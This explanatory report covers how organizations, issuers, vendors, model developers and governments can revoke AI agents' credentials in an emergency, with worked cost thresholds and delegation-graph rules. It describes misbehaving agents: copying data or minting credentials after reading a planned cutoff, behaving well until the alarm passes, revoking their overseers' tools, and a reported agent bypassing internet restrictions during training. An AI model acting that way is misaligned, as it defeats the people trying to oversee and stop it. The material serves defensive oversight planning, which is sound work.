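# Emergency revocation of credentials held by AI agents in many organizations

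## The credentials AI agents hold and what revoking them does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out, for instance by sending an email or changing a database record. Companies and public bodies let agents work inside their systems, and to do so the agents need credentials: passwords, tokens or cryptographic keys that a system accepts as proof that the caller may make a request. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. Administrators do this routinely for single employees and applications. Emergency revocation across many organizations is for cases where people stop trusting a whole agent product, the company that sells it or the model behind it, and want to end the agents' access everywhere within minutes or hours.

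An agent's deploying organization is the company or public body in whose systems it works. The agent vendor sells or hosts the product. The model developer trains the underlying model and usually serves it over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A fleet is all the running instances of one product, or of agents that share one model, however many organizations they work in.

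### How an agent gets access

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, subject to the same access principles as older web and mobile software. Agents usually get this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to her account on another. Before OAuth, users gave outside applications their passwords, and could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too (Hardt, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, 2012).

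A wholesale company might use an agent to read orders and complaints in the sales mailbox and update the customer database. During setup, the agent's software sends the sales manager's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, where she signs in and approves a scope, which is a list of permitted operations such as reading and sending mail. (An administrator can also authorize the agent in advance, so that employees have nothing to approve.) The authorization server is the issuer, which means it creates the credentials and can later declare them invalid. It returns a short code, which the agent's software exchanges for tokens. The software stores the tokens, often in a database where the agent vendor keeps credentials for many customers. It then attaches a token to each request, and the mail server, which is the service here, checks the token and provides the mail.

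The agent's software sends an access token with each request. This token has a particular scope and a limited lifetime, here one hour. When the hour is up, the mail server answers with an error, and the software sends its other token, the refresh token, to the authorization server, which issues a new access token. The refresh token never goes to the mail server. Nobody at the wholesale company has to do anything, so one approval by the sales manager can keep the agent in the mailbox for as long as the refresh token remains valid.

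How soon the revocation of an access token takes effect depends on how the mail server checks the token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, describe two designs. In one, the token is a reference number and the server queries the issuer about it on every request, so revocation takes effect at once. In the other, the token is self-contained. It carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature, which the server can verify without contacting the issuer. This saves a query on every request, but the mail server will go on accepting a revoked token until the hour is up unless the issuer has a separate way to notify it of revocations, for which no standard existed in 2013.

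The customer database instead accepts an API key, a secret string that identifies a program and often has no expiry date. What is attached to the key varies by product. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* describes a standard key that links a request to a project for billing but identifies no person or account whose permissions the service could look up. By default, such a key works for anyone, from anywhere. The database in the example presumably attaches permissions to its keys, since the agent can change records with one, but anyone who has the key can still use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service therefore cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program that sends the same string.

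Suppose finally that the agent files email attachments in the company's cloud storage. It does this through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The agent's software holds a private cryptographic key for the account, signs a short statement with it and exchanges the statement for an access token. On Google Cloud, the token lasts an hour by default, but the key never expires unless an administrator sets a limit. Google advises against expiry dates for keys in production systems because an expired key could cause an accidental outage. This advice is reasonable for a company mainly worried about downtime, but it means that old keys may still work when someone needs to revoke them.

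### What each off-switch leaves running

The wholesale company now wants to end the agent's access. Its staff can choose from at least six measures, and people often use "revoke" for several of them.

Revocation in the strict sense acts on one credential. Under the procedure of Lodderstedt and colleagues, the client program sends the token to the issuer with proof of its own identity, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to that client before invalidating it. Issuers that follow the standard must support this for refresh tokens and "should" support it for access tokens, though exceptions are allowed. When an issuer that can revoke access tokens receives a refresh token to revoke, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval. If the issuer can't revoke access tokens, the agent can no longer renew its access but can keep reading mail until its last access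 token expires.

Two features of the procedure are awkward in an emergency. The issuer returns the same success code whether it has just revoked a token or the token was already invalid, so a script that sends a list of outdated tokens will report success for every one. The procedure is also meant mainly for cleanup when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, not as a general defense against theft. It relies on the client to send the request, and the client may be the program that is no longer trusted. Account owners and issuers can cut access in other ways, so control over revocation varies by credential.

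Revoking the mailbox tokens leaves the agent with its API key and its service account. The agent's process keeps running, and any copies it has made of the mail remain. Credentials that someone obtained using the revoked tokens may still work. Revocation can also take time to take effect. Aikido, a security company, found in its own tests that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, compared with about five seconds for service account keys.

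Letting a credential expire takes no effort, but it helps only if nothing renews the credential. The mailbox access token lasts an hour, after which the agent can use the refresh token to get another. The API key and the service account key may have no expiry date.

Replacing a credential, which administrators call rotation, means creating a new key, installing it wherever the old one was in use and then deleting the old one. Google Cloud recommends this order so that legitimate work does not stop. The old key works until it is deleted, including for anyone who has stolen it. Deleting it does not revoke access tokens that someone has already obtained with it. On Google Cloud, an administrator cannot revoke these tokens individually, and they remain valid for up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the company has allowed longer lifetimes. The agent keeps its access after rotation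 because it receives the new key.

To block those leftover tokens, an administrator has to act on the account. Disabling it makes Google reject the account's existing tokens and refuse requests for new ones, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference page for the disable command. This also stops every other program that uses the account. The administrator can enable the account again after a false alarm, but if a token was stolen and she does so within the hour, the token will work again unless it has expired. Google therefore tells customers to wait out the token lifetime first. An administrator can instead apply a policy that denies the account sensitive permissions, which lets investigators examine the account intact. Disabling only the key prevents anyone from signing in with it but does not affect tokens already issued. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* recommends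 disabling a key as a reversible step before deleting it.

When an agent shares an API key with unrelated programs, revoking the key stops those programs too, so an administrator may hesitate to revoke it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run their agents on shared API keys, though the figure is second-hand and may be quite inaccurate.

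Stopping the process ends one running copy of the agent but leaves all its credentials valid. A restart brings the agent back with the same access, and a thief who has copied the tokens can keep using them. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organization has delegated. The distinction matters here because each can end while the others continue. They also note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, so stopping the agent completely requires finding them all.

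Switching off the model is the broadest measure, but in one respect the weakest, because it leaves the agents' credentials valid in their stores. If the model developer refuses further requests, agents that depend on its API stop getting new decisions in every organization at the same time. Jobs an agent has already scheduled may still run without the model, and the vendor can connect the agent to a different model. An agent that runs on a copy of the model outside the developer's servers is unaffected.

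After any of these measures, the agent is still a registered user of the company's systems, so it may be able to obtain new credentials. South therefore recommends that an organization that suspects a compromise not only revoke the agent's current credentials but also delete its identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system. His proposed mechanism builds on SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove employee accounts across many applications. The extension of SCIM to agents was still a draft in 2025. Surapani and colleagues add that suspending or retiring an agent should remain separate from deleting it, because investigators will need its records.

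### Stolen credentials and misbehaving agents

The right measure depends on what has gone wrong. In one kind of crisis, outsiders steal the credentials of an agent that is working properly. The Hacker News described such a case in an article contributed by a company that sells protection against these attacks. Attackers used valid refresh tokens belonging to Drift, a sales tool, to enter the Salesforce customer databases of more than 700 organizations. The attackers didn't have to log in, so the extra identity checks at login didn't stop them.

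After a thief steals an agent's credentials, the agent's vendor and its customers have the same goal, and they can revoke the stolen credentials, issue new ones and put the agent back to work. Stopping the agent's process or its model would achieve little, because the thief has copies of the credentials and can use them without either. The vendor and customers need to keep the new credentials secret, but they don't have to hide their plan from the agent.

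In the other kind of crisis, the agents act against their owners' wishes. The model may have acquired aims in training that its developer did not intend, or an attacker may have steered the agent with instructions hidden in a document or an email (prompt injection). Replacing the credentials does not help in this case, because the same agent receives the new ones. Misuse is also harder to detect, because the agent uses its own credentials from its usual location, and South observes that services often log an agent's calls in a form indistinguishable from the user's own. If the fault lies in the model, it may appear in many organizations at once.

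A misbehaving agent may also learn of the revocation in advance. The agent at the wholesale company reads the sales mailbox, so if the security team emails the sales staff about the cutoff, the agent receives the announcement too. A capable model could respond by copying data, creating more credentials where its permissions allow, or behaving well until the alarm has passed. A human thief could try some of this too, but would first have to find out about the plan, whereas the agent may receive it during its normal work. The agent may even run the software that is supposed to send the revocation requests.

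People disagree about how serious this could become. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that influence-seeking AI systems might behave usefully for as long as good behavior brings them more responsibility. Society would come to depend on them and might be unable to recover if many then failed together. On this argument, the systems gain leverage through access that people willingly grant them as they take on more useful tasks.

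People could respond by withdrawing the agents' access. Every credential in the wholesale company's example works only because a service that people control accepts it, and an agent without credentials cannot read the mailbox, however well it plans. But withdrawing access is enough only if people act in time in every organization concerned, no other access survives, and they can tolerate losing the work the agents were doing. Christiano's argument most strongly challenges the last condition. The others are largely practical matters, and evidence about existing systems can help settle them.

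### An invented fleet for calculations

A fixed example makes it easier to compare delays and workloads. The following fleet is invented; its numbers describe no real product, and their only merit is that they are easy to multiply. One agent product works in 1,000 organizations, with one agent in each. Every agent sends two requests a second, day and night, and holds three credentials:

- a one-hour access token with its refresh token, counted as one credential because both come from the same approval;
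- an API key;
- a service account key.

The fleet thus holds 3,000 credentials and sends 2,000 requests a second, or 7.2 million an hour. If 990 organizations cut off their agents completely and ten do nothing, those ten agents still send 72,000 requests in the next hour.

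## Who has the power to revoke them

The 3,000 credentials in the invented fleet come from different issuers. In each organization, a mail provider issued one, a database supplier another and a cloud company the third. The customers' administrators, the issuers, the agent vendor, the model developer and governments can each end some of the fleet's access, but none of them alone can invalidate every credential.

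### The organization where the agent works

An administrator at the wholesale company can revoke all three of its agent's credentials by withdrawing the approval at the mail provider, deleting the API key in the customer database and disabling the service account. Many companies also run an identity provider, a central system through which employees and programs sign in to other applications. Blocking the agent there prevents new sign-ins to the connected applications. The database will still accept the API key, because a program that presents a key does not sign in.

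How much one person can revoke in one step depends on the service. GitHub, a platform where companies store and develop software, gives the owners of an enterprise account two ways to act on all members' tokens and keys at once. They can remove the credentials' access to resources behind the company's single sign-on, which leaves the credentials valid elsewhere. They can also delete the credentials, but only if the company manages its employees' GitHub accounts itself. A company without single sign-on or managed accounts can't do either, though it can set a policy that makes personal tokens expire.

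Both actions cover credentials that act for a user. They don't cover installation tokens, which an application receives when a company installs it to act as itself, as it might install an agent. An owner who revokes everything for all users could therefore break her employees' scripts while an installed agent keeps running until she also suspends or uninstalls the application. GitHub reserves the bulk actions for major incidents and warns that recovery could take months of work. It also emails the affected users and deletes credentials in batches, so an agent that can read those emails might be warned before its own credentials are deleted.

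The administrator has no power outside the company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that an organization has "unilateral reach" only where it governs every agent involved. When several organizations put agents into a shared environment, each loses that reach. If a supplier's agent places orders in the wholesale company's system, the wholesale company can shut it out of that system, but the supplier's own credentials for the agent stay valid everywhere else. Whatever the wholesale company does about its own agent, the other 999 agents in the fleet keep working.

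### Platforms and agent vendors

An issuer can revoke credentials across many organizations at once. Suppose one mail provider served all 1,000 customers in the fleet. The agent vendor would normally have registered its product with that provider once, so the provider could invalidate all 1,000 approvals by blocking the product. The other 2,000 credentials would still work. If the customers used several mail providers, each provider could block the product only for its own customers.

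The identity software company Okta uses the term "trust domain" for the area that one identity provider controls. An agent product sold to many companies works in many trust domains. Each domain checks tokens on its own, and Okta points out that a domain that revokes a credential has no standard way to notify the others. Okta sells products meant to help with this, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way. But it concedes that its system for tracing agents' access covers only one trust domain so far, and that the problem remains unsolved between organizations.

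The agent vendor can ask every mail provider to revoke the tokens issued to its product, because it is the registered client at each of them. Drift did this after its tokens were stolen. The vendor usually can't request revocation of API keys and service account keys, because its customers created them, but it can delete its own copies.

If a misbehaving agent runs on the vendor's servers, deleting the vendor's copies of the keys may be enough, provided that the agent has not stored them somewhere else. A thief who has already copied the keys can still use them. If an intruder controls the vendor's systems, the vendor may not be able to carry out its own revocations reliably, and its customers have little reason to trust a message saying that it has. The customers then have to go to the issuers directly.

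### Switching off a model

A model developer can invalidate the keys that agents use to call its model. It did not issue the agents' credentials for mailboxes, databases or cloud storage, and it usually has no record of them. Two events in 2026 show what happens when a developer cuts off access to its model.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. McCann's *Anthropic Restores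 Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) says the Department of Commerce gave the order. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after suspending it.

The suspension affected customers' agents. It covered Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the platform on which other companies build their own agents, and access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, in the Estonian outlet am.ee, Anthropic told developers that running Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and that requests to the model through the platform would fail. New sessions in Anthropic's own products would start on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic advised companies that had built on Fable 5 to switch to another model.

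A company that followed this advice had its agent working again on a different model, presumably with the same credentials, since changing the model gives no reason to replace them. The order concerned only access to two models, so leaving the credentials in place was not a failure of the order. But the suspension would not have stopped a thief who had copied the wholesale company's refresh token on June 11 from using it on June 13.

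A credential can also pass from one agent to another. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. Shutting down the model behind the other laboratory's agent would not have disabled the token.

The scope of OpenAI's own pause in September 2026 is harder to interpret. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then, without any reported government order, decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes this wording from OpenAI's report. Inference means running a trained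 model, which happens whenever a customer uses an agent, so read literally, the wording could cover customers' agents too.

Other reports suggest a narrower meaning. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, mentions only a halt to training. An earlier pause, after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, covered inference in OpenAI's research clusters, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September wording may well refer to the same kind of internal work. If OpenAI had withdrawn its best models from paying customers, it would probably have sent them a notice like Anthropic's. The question remains open, however, because OpenAI did not say which other models the pause covered or how broad it was, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento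 de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, failed for 68 minutes on Friday, September 25, the day OpenAI announced the pause, but the timing alone is no evidence that the pause caused the failure. Users saw messages about invalid API keys, and the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026) that some users suspected a fault in one of Codex's own internal keys.

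### What governments can order

The June order was an export control on certain people's use of a model. It worked through a company that the US government could compel. It did not require any mail provider or cloud company to revoke a token.

European law also applies mainly to the product. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes the large language models behind most agents, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Separately, national authorities can require the operator of an AI system that presents a risk, which could include an agent product, to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Although that deadline is short for product regulation, it is a long time to leave a stolen token active.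 Withdrawing a model or system also does not by itself invalidate the credentials that customers have given the agent.

In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies about the security of their information systems, including credentials. The Secretary does so through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2024, after Russian state hackers had stolen email from Microsoft, CISA issued a directive requiring agencies to deal with exposed passwords, tokens and API keys. The agencies had to make the changes themselves. These directives don't bind private companies or cover military and intelligence systems, so if the invented fleet worked in 950 companies and 50 civilian agencies, CISA could order only the 50 agencies to cut it off.

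A government's order to a company can affect customers in other countries. According to am.ee, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said that the Fable 5 suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, and he linked it to technological sovereignty. The British government had no formal part in the decision that cut off British customers' access to the model.

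Governments may also give conflicting orders. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the European Union, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI, so a company that satisfies one government may incur liability under another. A multinational company could be ordered to cut off an agent in one country and required to keep the same service running in another. If its offices in the two countries share a service account, it cannot easily comply with both requirements.

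| Holder of power | Credentials it can invalidate | Organizations at once | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organization | Those for its own systems and accounts, as far as each service provides the means | One | The same product in other organizations |
| Issuer or service | Those that it issued or accepts | All its customers that use the agent | Credentials from other issuers |
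| Agent vendor | OAuth tokens issued to its product | All its customers | Keys that customers created, if someone else has a copy |
| Model developer | Keys for calling its model | All that use the model through its servers | Credentials for mail, data and cloud accounts; copies of the model on other servers |
| Government | None directly; it orders others to act | Those under its legal power, and often foreign customers of a company it can compel | Issuers and organizations that it cannot compel |

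### Withdrawing authority by contract

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying AI agents' credentials to a legal relationship. In common law, a principal is a person or company that authorizes someone else to act on its behalf and can end that authority. A registry would list every AI agent with the person legally responsible for it, and the agent's credentials would derive from its entry. Each participating organization would run software that checks an agent's request before the action goes ahead.

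When the principal withdraws an agent's authority, a control system notifies the agent's checkpoint, which refuses all further actions by the agent. Every credential derived from the entry becomes invalid, including those of subordinate agents, so nobody has to find and revoke them one by one. The system also notifies the checkpoints of other participating organizations, which refuse the agent too. It records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so people can measure the delay.

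For the wholesale company, one withdrawal would replace three separate revocations. But if each customer is responsible for its own agent, the fleet would still have 1,000 principals. Under the proposal, the contracts can get around this by also naming a decision by a binding authority as a trigger. A regulator's decision could then take effect in every organization whose contract contained such a clause.

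GitHub already has a small version of this cascade. When an enterprise deletes a personal access token, GitHub also deletes any deploy keys (keys for a single code repository) that were created with that token. It does not delete deploy keys created through its website. A cascade can revoke a derived credential only if the issuer has recorded which credential it came from. In the proposed scheme, the registry would have to keep these records across many issuers.

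The scheme covers only organizations that take part, so a mail provider without a checkpoint would go on accepting the agent's tokens. If the agent had made an unregistered copy of itself, the copy would have no derived credential to revoke. Participants would refuse the copy for that reason, but other organizations might let it in. The contracts may also require notice or allow time to remedy a breach, and the system enforces these periods before a revocation takes effect. The periods would protect companies from a hasty partner, but they would also delay the cutoff in an emergency.

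Even perfect software would leave a legal problem. A business that deals with an agent in good faith, without having heard that its authority has ended, can generally still hold the principal to the deal. The wholesale company might have to pay for goods that its agent ordered after the revocation. Blycha and colleagues suggest contracts under which a recorded revocation counts as notice. Such contracts bind only the parties, and the researchers think legislation is necessary for everyone else. They also list a protocol specification, a threat model and empirical tests as work still to do, and nobody has yet measured the design's speed.

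### One switch or many

The case for a single switch is strongest when the fault lies in a model that many organizations use. Each organization sees only its own agent, and many have nobody on duty at night who could judge whether a strange request is an isolated mistake. A developer or public authority with reports from many customers could recognize the pattern earlier. It could also stop all the agents without waiting for the slowest organizations to act. The Fable 5 order arrived late on a Friday and still led to a cutoff for every customer.

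That cutoff was also indiscriminate, which is the best argument for dispersed control. The wholesale company can probably manage for a day without an agent in its sales mailbox. A hospital that uses the same product to schedule operations may need to arrange cover first, and only people at the hospital know how long that takes. They may also know of credentials that appear in nobody else's records, such as a key that an employee pasted into the agent's settings. The law firm Steptoe warns in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, its comment on the June suspension, that a team relying on one model may lose it without notice and for an indefinite time. With dispersed control, a mistaken decision stops work in only one organization.

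Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* argues more generally that no single company can secure AI agents, and that doing so requires the kind of cooperation that the internet's independently run networks depend on. This is an opinion about security as a whole, but it fits how credentials work. The organizations have no common issuer, so a central body that wanted to revoke the fleet's access today could only send instructions to the mail providers, database suppliers, cloud companies and customers. Each recipient would still have to revoke the credentials it controls, so some access would again last until the slowest of them had acted.

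A thousand administrators can together invalidate all 3,000 credentials, but only if each of them hears of the danger, believes the warning and acts on it. The lack of a common issuer therefore weakens the case for both central and dispersed control, and favors dividing the work. Large issuers and the vendor can quickly suspend a product for many customers, preferably in a way that they can undo. The customers then have to find and delete the keys that the suspension missed, because few others know those keys exist.

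A universal registry like the one Blycha and colleagues propose would make a true central switch more feasible, since all participating services would follow the same record. It would also give its operator power over every agent in the registry. Partly for this reason, Blycha and colleagues want the state to run or accredit the registry, under an operator with a duty of independence, so that the records do not depend on a foreign vendor's license terms. That would protect the wholesale company from a vendor's commercial interests but not from a government that misused the switch.

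### Misuse of the power to revoke

Anyone who can revoke credentials in many organizations can also stop legitimate work in all of them. State-backed hackers already seek this kind of access. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, one group, Silk Typhoon, has made the credentials of companies that manage administrator access for others a primary target. A central revocation service would be even more useful to such a group. An intruder could cut off the programs that monitor for attacks before going further, or secretly disable the service so that it failed when people needed it.

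A central switch for revoking agents' credentials would spread a mistaken revocation as far as a correct one. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at between 5.4 and 10 billion dollars. The update did not revoke anything, but CrowdStrike could change software on its customers' machines at once, and customers had accepted this because fast updates protect them from attacks. The reason for building a central revocation switch would be much the same.

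A lawful holder may also use the power on weak grounds. The June directive gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and in one case got the model to show how to exploit a software flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed that such a finding justified a recall. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot weigh it against the government's evidence. They can see, however, that an order about foreign nationals also shut out American customers, because Anthropic had no more selective way to restrict access.

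Attackers can abuse a revocation procedure that is too easy to use. In *NEBULA*, a specification for refresh tokens, Teodori (2026) describes such a flaw in one of his earlier designs. Each token consists mainly of a public part, which the server uses to look up the record, and a secret part, which proves that the caller holds the token. The early design required only the public part to revoke a token. Since that part may appear in log files and in the database, anyone who saw a log could end a stranger's session. In the corrected design, the server verifies the secret part before it revokes the token and all others from the same login.

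This protects against strangers, but it does not suit an emergency across many organizations, because the people who want to revoke the tokens often don't have them. The tokens are in the vendor's database or in a thief's possession. Teodori therefore also lets an administrator revoke all of a user's tokens without presenting any of them. The application must itself check that the administrator is entitled to do this. The security of mass revocation thus depends on protecting a few administrator accounts.

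On GitHub, an enterprise owner must type a confirmation before revoking all users' credentials. This helps prevent accidental revocations, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the owner's account. The same actions are available through an API, so a program with sufficient permissions can also carry them out, including an AI agent that the company uses for security work. If the agent turned against its owners, it could revoke the credentials of the tools they needed to stop it. They could not reverse this, because GitHub does not let anyone restore a credential's single sign-on authorization after it has been revoked. Staff would have to create new credentials and install them in every program that had used the old ones.

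## Deciding when to revoke and how widely

The people who hold these powers have to decide when to cut off access and how much to cut off, often before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Evidence for each scope

The wholesale company's administrator could revoke one leaked API key and leave the agent's other two credentials alone. At the widest scope, governments and large issuers could try to cut off all AI agents. The scopes in between overlap, because an organization may use agents from several vendors and a vendor may offer its product on several models.

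| Scope | What loses access | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | One of an agent's three credentials | The key appeared in a public place, or someone used it from an unfamiliar location, and nothing else looks wrong |
| One agent | All three of its credentials | The agent did things its owners had not asked for, or an intruder controlled the software that runs it |
| One organization | Every agent in it, whoever sold them | An intruder controls the organization's identity provider or administrator accounts |
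| One vendor's product | The invented fleet, with 3,000 credentials | A break-in at the vendor's token store, or the same unexplained behavior in organizations that share only the product |
| Every agent on one model | The fleet and other vendors' agents on that model | The same behavior in different products that share the model, or a developer's finding that the model has dangerous aims |
| All agents | Agents on every developer's models | A spreading attack that works on models from several developers, or agents on different models acting together against their owners |

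Extending a revocation from one organization to many is the hardest step to justify, because it depends on comparing what happened in different organizations. Suppose that agents in 20 of the fleet's 1,000 organizations start sending customer records to an unknown address. If the agents in all 20 had just read the same supplier's price list, the most likely cause is an instruction hidden in that document, and it may be enough to suspend those agents and block the document. If the 20 organizations have only the product in common, the vendor's software is the suspected cause. If the vendor offers two models and all 20 organizations' agents run on the same one, the model may also be the cause, especially if other vendors' agents on that model are doing the same thing.

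This comparison takes time and requires records from companies that may be competitors. The good behavior of the other 980 agents is also ambiguous. It is evidence against a fault in the product if that fault would appear in every agent at once, but a model waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would also behave well.

### A threshold for revoking

A simple calculation can help decide when to revoke. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the agents keep their access, *L* the loss that revocation would prevent if the harm is real, and *C* the loss the interruption would cause. Revocation is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

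Suppose cutting off the invented fleet for a day would cost $2 million, or $2,000 per organization, and could prevent a loss of $200 million. The threshold probability of harm for revoking is then 2 / 200, or 1%. If investigators put the probability at 3%, revocation prevents an expected loss of $6 million, so they should go ahead. At 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of only $1 million, so they should wait.

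*L* includes only the loss that revocation can still prevent. If thieves have already done half the damage, *L* falls to $100 million and the threshold rises to 2%. Investigators who wait for better evidence may therefore need stronger evidence than before.

With a threshold this low, most revocations will be mistakes. A team that acts whenever the probability is exactly 1% will be wrong 99 times out of 100. In theory it breaks even, because the interruptions cost $200 million for each $200 million loss it prevents. But its customers would probably lose patience long before the hundredth revocation and ask for exemptions, which would make justified revocations less effective. The harm from a mistaken revocation therefore includes some loss of protection from later ones, as well as the lost work and the effort of issuing new credentials.

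A suspension that can be undone is justified at a much lower probability of danger. Suppose that suspending the fleet for four hours costs $100,000, that investigators can establish for certain in that time whether the danger is real, and that a full revocation, at an additional $2 million, follows only if it is. Suspension is then worthwhile when *p* × $198 million exceeds $100,000, so the threshold is about 0.05%, a twentieth of what it was. This result depends heavily on the investigation settling the question. Four hours may be enough to trace a stolen token, but are very unlikely to be enough to show whether a model has acquired hidden aims.

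The same difficulty undermines the basic calculation. Investigators of stolen tokens can estimate a probability from logs and earlier thefts, but they have few earlier cases to draw on when a model may be deceiving its owners. One expert might say 0.1% and another 5%, which gives an expected loss of $200,000 or $10 million, compared with the $2 million cost of revocation. The average of the two estimates, 2.55%, favors revocation, but almost entirely because of the second expert.

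It is better to agree in advance on events that people can observe, such as the same unexplained transfer of data in three organizations, and on the suspension that should follow. The choice of three is still a judgment about probability, but people can make it calmly and correct it after each false alarm. If they reason from the worst case instead, imagining a loss of $200 billion lowers the probability needed to justify a cutoff to 0.001%, and almost any rumor would meet that threshold.

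Agents that run essential services also make a single decision for the whole fleet unsuitable. Suppose ten of the 1,000 organizations are hospitals, where an interruption would cost $1 million each instead of $2,000. The total cost rises to about $12 million and the threshold for the whole fleet to 6%. If the preventable loss is spread evenly, at $200,000 per organization, the threshold for the other 990 is still 1%, so waiting for 6% would delay their revocation too long. At the hospitals, the interruption costs more than the loss it would prevent, so no probability would justify it.

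If the harm stays inside each organization, it is reasonable to cut off the 990 and let the hospitals keep their agents under closer supervision until staff can take over. If a misbehaving agent in a hospital could attack other organizations, much of the loss falls on outsiders, and a calculation that counts only the hospital's own losses will favor leaving the agent on. Interrupting a hospital's agent may also cause deaths, which makes any dollar figure for the interruption disputable.

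### When another grant still supports the agent

Agents also delegate tasks to one another, so people may want to withdraw one delegation without stopping the agent that received it. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a root, which is a source of authority that the services already trust.

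Suppose the wholesale company uses agent A for orders and agent B for complaints, and both get their authority directly from the root. Both delegate to agent C, which looks up customers, and C delegates to agent D, which updates their records. If the company withdraws A's delegation to C, C and D keep working because C still has a chain to the root through B. A simpler method, called a tree cascade, would cut off C and everything below it, which would also stop the complaints work.

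In symbols, reach(*G*) is the set of agents in graph *G* that a chain connects to a root. If *e* is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning those that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example this set is empty. If B had never delegated to C, it would contain C and D. If D then belonged to a supplier, the wholesale company might cut off C and miss D, because it can revoke only within its own systems.

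Software should evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the company withdraws A's and B's delegations to C at the same time. Software that checks each withdrawal separately will cut off nobody, because each time the other delegation still supports C. It has to remove both delegations first and then check whether any chain still supports C. In nearly 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, Liu and colleagues found that separate checks missed at least one agent that should have been cut off about 21% of the time. That error could matter a lot in an emergency, when people withdraw many permissions together.

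The paper also reports test workflows run in LangGraph, a toolkit for building systems of agents. In all 320 withdrawals where another grant remained, the paper's rule kept the shared agent working and the tree cascade cut it off. This follows from the definitions, so it is little evidence of how the rule would perform in practice. The more useful finding is that agents had more than one source of authority in 13 of 25 test setups and in 31 of 47 workflow graphs taken from public code. Shared agents therefore seem fairly common, although nobody has shown how often companies need to withdraw one grant and keep another.

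Whether the rule is good depends on why the company withdrew the delegation. If the orders project has ended, or someone approved A's delegation by mistake, there is no reason to stop the complaints work. But if C has been copying customer records, it can continue under B's authority, and B's delegation shows only that somebody once trusted C. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent or organization suits other cases, such as a stolen key. Revoking C also cuts off D, whose only delegation chain runs through C, but A and B keep working. If all four agents run on the suspect model, all four have to be revoked.

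Two chains may also be less independent than they look. The same manager may have approved both delegations based on one security review, or C may have persuaded B to delegate to it. In an emergency involving an untrusted agent, it would be safer to count only grants that a person has confirmed since the new evidence appeared. For an ordinary change of staff or projects, this precaution would create a lot of work for no benefit.

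### Human approval and automatic triggers

A person who has to approve a revocation can ask whether a strange request has an innocent explanation, but the delay can allow more damage. If the people responsible for the hypothetical fleet need 30 minutes to meet and decide, the agents send another 3.6 million requests while they do. The approver may also depend on a summary that the suspect agent helped to write.

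A program can revoke access in less than a second, but only in response to signals that its designers chose beforehand. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested one such signal, a planted fake key that no legitimate program should have a reason to use. The experiment used a mock records service with a debugging page that gave the key to any client that asked. When a client presented the key, a gateway in front of the service blocked that client for 15 minutes, even if it also had a valid key.

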